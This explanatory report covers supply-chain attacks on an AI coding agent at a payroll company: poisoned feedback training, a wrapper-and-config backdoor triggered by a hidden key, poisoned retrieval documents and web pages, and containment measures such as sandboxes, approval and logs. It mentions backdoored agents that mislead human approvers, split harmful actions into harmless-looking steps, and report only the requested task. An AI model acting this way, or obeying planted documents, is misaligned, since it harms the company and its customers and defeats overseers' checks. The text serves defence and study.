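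Outsiders can detect some of these changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent hosted models the same tiny prompt every hour and recorded the probabilities reported for the first token of the answer. These fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token *i* in two periods, and *n* is the number of different tokens, the size of the change is

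*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.

To judge whether *S* is unusually large, they repeatedly shuffled the answers from both periods into two random groups and recalculated *S* each time. If the real *S* exceeds nearly all the values from the shuffled groups, something has probably changed.

They monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model on a particular service, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models run by hosting companies. The method can't distinguish tampering from a change in hardware or software, so many of the changes may have been harmless. Monitoring costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through a large gateway service returned the probabilities the method requires.

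Harmful changes to hosted services have happened. Chauvin and colleagues point to three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered standing instructions. Grok's developer blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

These findings would matter to the payroll company if it rented its open-weight model from a host. Abraham and Bucknall found that hosts gave incomplete information about compression and changes made by the original supplier. A customer could therefore unknowingly receive a compressed model, and compression can activate a hidden backdoor.

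The company will eventually want a newer version, which the supplier may have trained on users' ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed how an ordinary user could exploit such training. The attacker can only request and rate the model's answers, not write them, so they ask the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and give a positive rating when it chooses the false one. The random choice helps because training can't reinforce an answer the model never gives, and has little effect on one it always gives.

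To find the upper limit of the attack, the researchers put poisoned examples directly into the training data, where they made up 10% of 2,000 examples. A model with 7 billion weights then gave the false answer to 93% of open questions, while its general knowledge score fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. An attacker who can only submit prompts and ratings has less control, but the researchers report that hundreds of these interactions were enough to spread false facts and insecure coding habits. A real supplier collects far more feedback and may filter it, so it is unclear whether the same number would work.

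The company can run the old and new versions of the model on the same tasks before switching. This would probably reveal a general decline in performance but miss a single planted falsehood.

### Files that are harmful only in combination

The company also has to install the files that come with the model. These can include a configuration file, which holds settings, and a wrapper, which is a program that prepares the model's input and can edit its output. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, August 2026) showed how an attacker could split a hidden function between these two files without changing the weights.

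The wrapper contains a hidden marker, and the configuration file contains two codes, *a* and *h*. Every time the wrapper runs, it checks whether

HMAC_*k*(marker) = *a* and SHA-256(*N*(*W*)) = *h*.

HMAC is a hash that nobody can compute without the secret key *k*. *W* is the wrapper's own text, and *N* removes differences in spacing and comments. The wrapper alters the model's output only if both conditions hold. Someone who inspects only the configuration file sees two meaningless codes. Any change to the wrapper's code beyond spacing and comments disables the hidden function, so a user who edits the code before testing it would see nothing wrong.

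Arif and colleagues tested the method with 15 models, and it activated whenever both conditions held. In the five models they used for their main tests, the altered output reached the user in 91% to 100% of cases. They then tried scanners that inspect each file, a filter for suspicious prompts, and signatures that did not cover the wrapper or configuration file. With any one of these defences, the alteration still got through in 68% to 82% of cases.

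The attack is less practical than these success rates make it look. The wrapper works only if the secret key is on the user's machine. The published files don't contain the key, so an attacker would have to get it into the company's settings some other way. The alterations were also harmless, such as a banner added to each answer. Hiding the function in either file alone also worked, and combining the two mainly made the function harder to find.

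The experiment shows that verifying only the weights is not enough. The payroll company should record the hash of every file in the download and compare each one with the supplier's. Arif and colleagues point out that a signature covering all the files blocks the attack if an outsider altered the files after the supplier signed them. It gives no protection if a malicious employee at the supplier tampered with them before signing.

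### Poisoned documents

A sound model in a sound program can still give bad answers because of the text it is given. To work, a planted document must resemble the question closely enough for the retrieval program to select it, and must lead the model to the attacker's answer.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) wrote each planted document in two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to make the model give the attacker's answer. They added five documents per question to a collection of about 2.7 million, and on one set of questions the model gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) described an attack that needs only one document per question.

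Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) applied the idea to programming in *CodePoisonRAG*. They took sound examples of code, introduced a chosen security flaw into each and added comments calling it safe. They placed 85 of these examples, one per programming task, among 12,053 sound ones. For every task, the poisoned example was among the three that the retrieval program gave the model. The table shows how often the model's own code then contained the chosen flaw, with and without a defence that adds security advice to the prompt.

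| Model | No defence | With security advice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion weights | 80% | 40% |
| Code Llama, 13 billion weights | 93% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 16 billion weights | 80% | 60% |

The attacker doesn't need to predict a programmer's exact words. The attack on Code Llama succeeded in 79 of 85 cases with the original requests and in 78 when the researchers reworded them. But all three models were small enough to run on a laptop, and the researchers turned off built-in reasoning, so a stronger agent that checks its work might avoid more flaws. Models also write some insecure code without poisoning, so the planted examples may not account for every flaw.

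Planted documentation can also lead to a harmful command. *ImportSnare* (2025) describes an attacker who publishes a malicious software package along with documentation that recommends it. A coding agent that finds the documentation may suggest the package. If the agent or a programmer installs it, the attacker's code can run on the company's machines.

If the agent searches the open web, the attacker doesn't need access to the company's document store. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied agents that search the web and write reports. These agents often retrieved the same few Reddit threads and similar pages for many different questions on a topic. The researchers simulated an attack by changing the search results the agents received, without altering any real page. Adding as few as 13 words to one result made the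 agents name a promoted product in 38% to 51% of the reports for which they received that result.

AI systems have already repeated false claims that people planted on the real web. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a reporter describes publishing an invented ranking of journalists who eat hot dogs on a personal website. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating it. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) cites a news report that several chatbots recommended a fictional health bracelet called Apollo-9. Both subjects were obscure or invented, so few genuine pages contradicted the claims. An attacker might find it harder to change answers about a popular programming library, but a rarely used one may have equally little documentation.

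The payroll company can turn off web search and let the agent read only internal documents and reviewed copies of official manuals. For document stores, LLNL recommends approved sources, signatures and controlled updates. These restrictions remove useful information. In the experiments with research agents, excluding user-written pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse. An attack can still come through approved sources, because an employee can plant a document and a coding agent has to read outside developers' code and comments.

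### Limiting what the agent can do

Each of these controls can fail, so the company also needs measures that limit the damage whatever the cause. Hu and colleagues recommend checking the agent's actions before they run, because a harmful command can do no damage until it runs, whatever triggered it. The table shows how common measures affect three kinds of harm.

| Measure | Wrong answer | Insecure code | Harmful command |
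|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox (a closed environment) | No effect | No effect after the code leaves the sandbox | Confines the damage |
| Least privilege (only the access the task needs) | No effect | Limits the damage if the finished product also has little access | Protects whatever the agent can't reach |
| Blocked outbound connections | No effect | Keeps out unapproved packages | Stops most downloads and theft, but not deletion |
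| List of allowed actions | No effect | Little effect | Stops unlisted commands |
| Human approval | Helps if the person checks the facts | Can catch flaws before release | Works if the person recognises the danger |
| Logging | Helps trace the source later | Helps find other affected code | Helps detect and investigate the damage |
| Switching to another model | Prevents repeats if the model was the cause | Does not repair existing code | Prevents repeats if the model was the cause |

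For each task, the payroll company gives the agent a temporary copy of the relevant code in a sandbox, with no access to customers' payroll data. The sandbox has to contain the agent's tools as well as the model because, as LLNL's guide notes, a tool runs on the machine that hosts it, which may not be the machine that runs the model. The guide also recommends read-only access by default and narrow credentials that expire quickly. A harmful command could still destroy the temporary copy or read any secrets that programmers had left in the code.

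Next, the company blocks outbound connections, including lookups of unapproved internet names. The agent gets software packages from an internal collection that staff have checked. If a backdoored model tries to download and run a script from an attacker's site, as in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the download fails. The block doesn't stop a command that only deletes files, because that needs no connection. The agent must still send finished work to the company's code repository, so it could hide stolen information in a change that outsiders can later read.

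A list of allowed commands gives limited protection against a backdoored coding agent, because the agent has to run tests and can also edit them. If the list permits the test program, the agent could put a harmful action in a test and run it without using a forbidden command. The list is still useful against simple attacks, but the company has to rely on the sandbox to contain the rest.

Human approval works best for a few important steps. If programmers had to approve every command, they would probably soon stop reading them. The company could require approval only for deleting shared files, changing access rights, adding a package and merging code into the product. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) points out that approval can also fail if an agent gives a misleading explanation or spreads a dangerous action over several harmless-looking steps.

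Before a merge, a programmer reviews the code and a program scans it for known flaws. Suppose, for illustration, that the programmer catches 80% of planted flaws and the scanner catches 50%. If their mistakes were independent, 10% of the flaws would get past both (0.2 × 0.5). In practice they probably miss many of the same subtle flaws, so the share could be as high as 20%. Comments that describe flawed code as safe may also mislead the programmer, if the agent copies them from a poisoned example.

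The company keeps its logs outside the sandbox, where the agent can't change them. The logs should record the model's version, the documents the agent retrieved, every command it ran and every change it made. The agent's own reply is a poor substitute for them, because backdoored agents in experiments often reported only the task the user had requested. Logs don't prevent the first harmful action, and they help only if someone reviews them or sets up alerts.

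The evidence for safeguards like these is thin. Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents, published up to July 2026, and found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to an attack. Only 278 of these links had been tested directly, and the reviewers rated the protection as strong in 32, partial in 107 and limited in 139. Just 48 of the 452 safeguards they counted were meant to contain the damage of a successful attack. These figures reflect what researchers chose to study and don't show that sandboxes usually fail.

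### Switching models after an incident

Only 14 of the 452 safeguards repair a compromised system, for example by replacing the agent or restoring older software, and two support the wider response after an incident. Preparing for repair and incident response matters most to a company that can't retrain a faulty model itself.

The payroll company keeps a second approved model installed and regularly tests it on a fixed set of the company's coding tasks, with the same tools and restrictions as the main model. Otherwise the company might discover during an emergency that the backup can't use its tools or is too slow. Even if the two models were built from different base models, both could have been trained on the same poisoned web pages.

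Before switching models, staff should find out whether the model was the cause. They can repeat the request in a sandbox without the retrieved documents. If the insecure code disappears, a poisoned document is the likely cause, and a new model that reads it may make the same mistake. If the problem remains, they can try the request with the backup model. Neither test is conclusive, because an agent's behaviour can vary from run to run.

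Staff can then use the logs to find other code that the agent wrote with the same model or document, and cancel any credentials the agent might have exposed. But no measure can take back information that a thief has already copied, or reverse a decision that someone made because of a wrong answer.

Harm from insecure code that passes review is the hardest for this company to contain. Once the company releases the code in a payroll update, the code runs on customers' computers, outside the agent's sandbox, with access to the salaries and bank details of the customers' employees.
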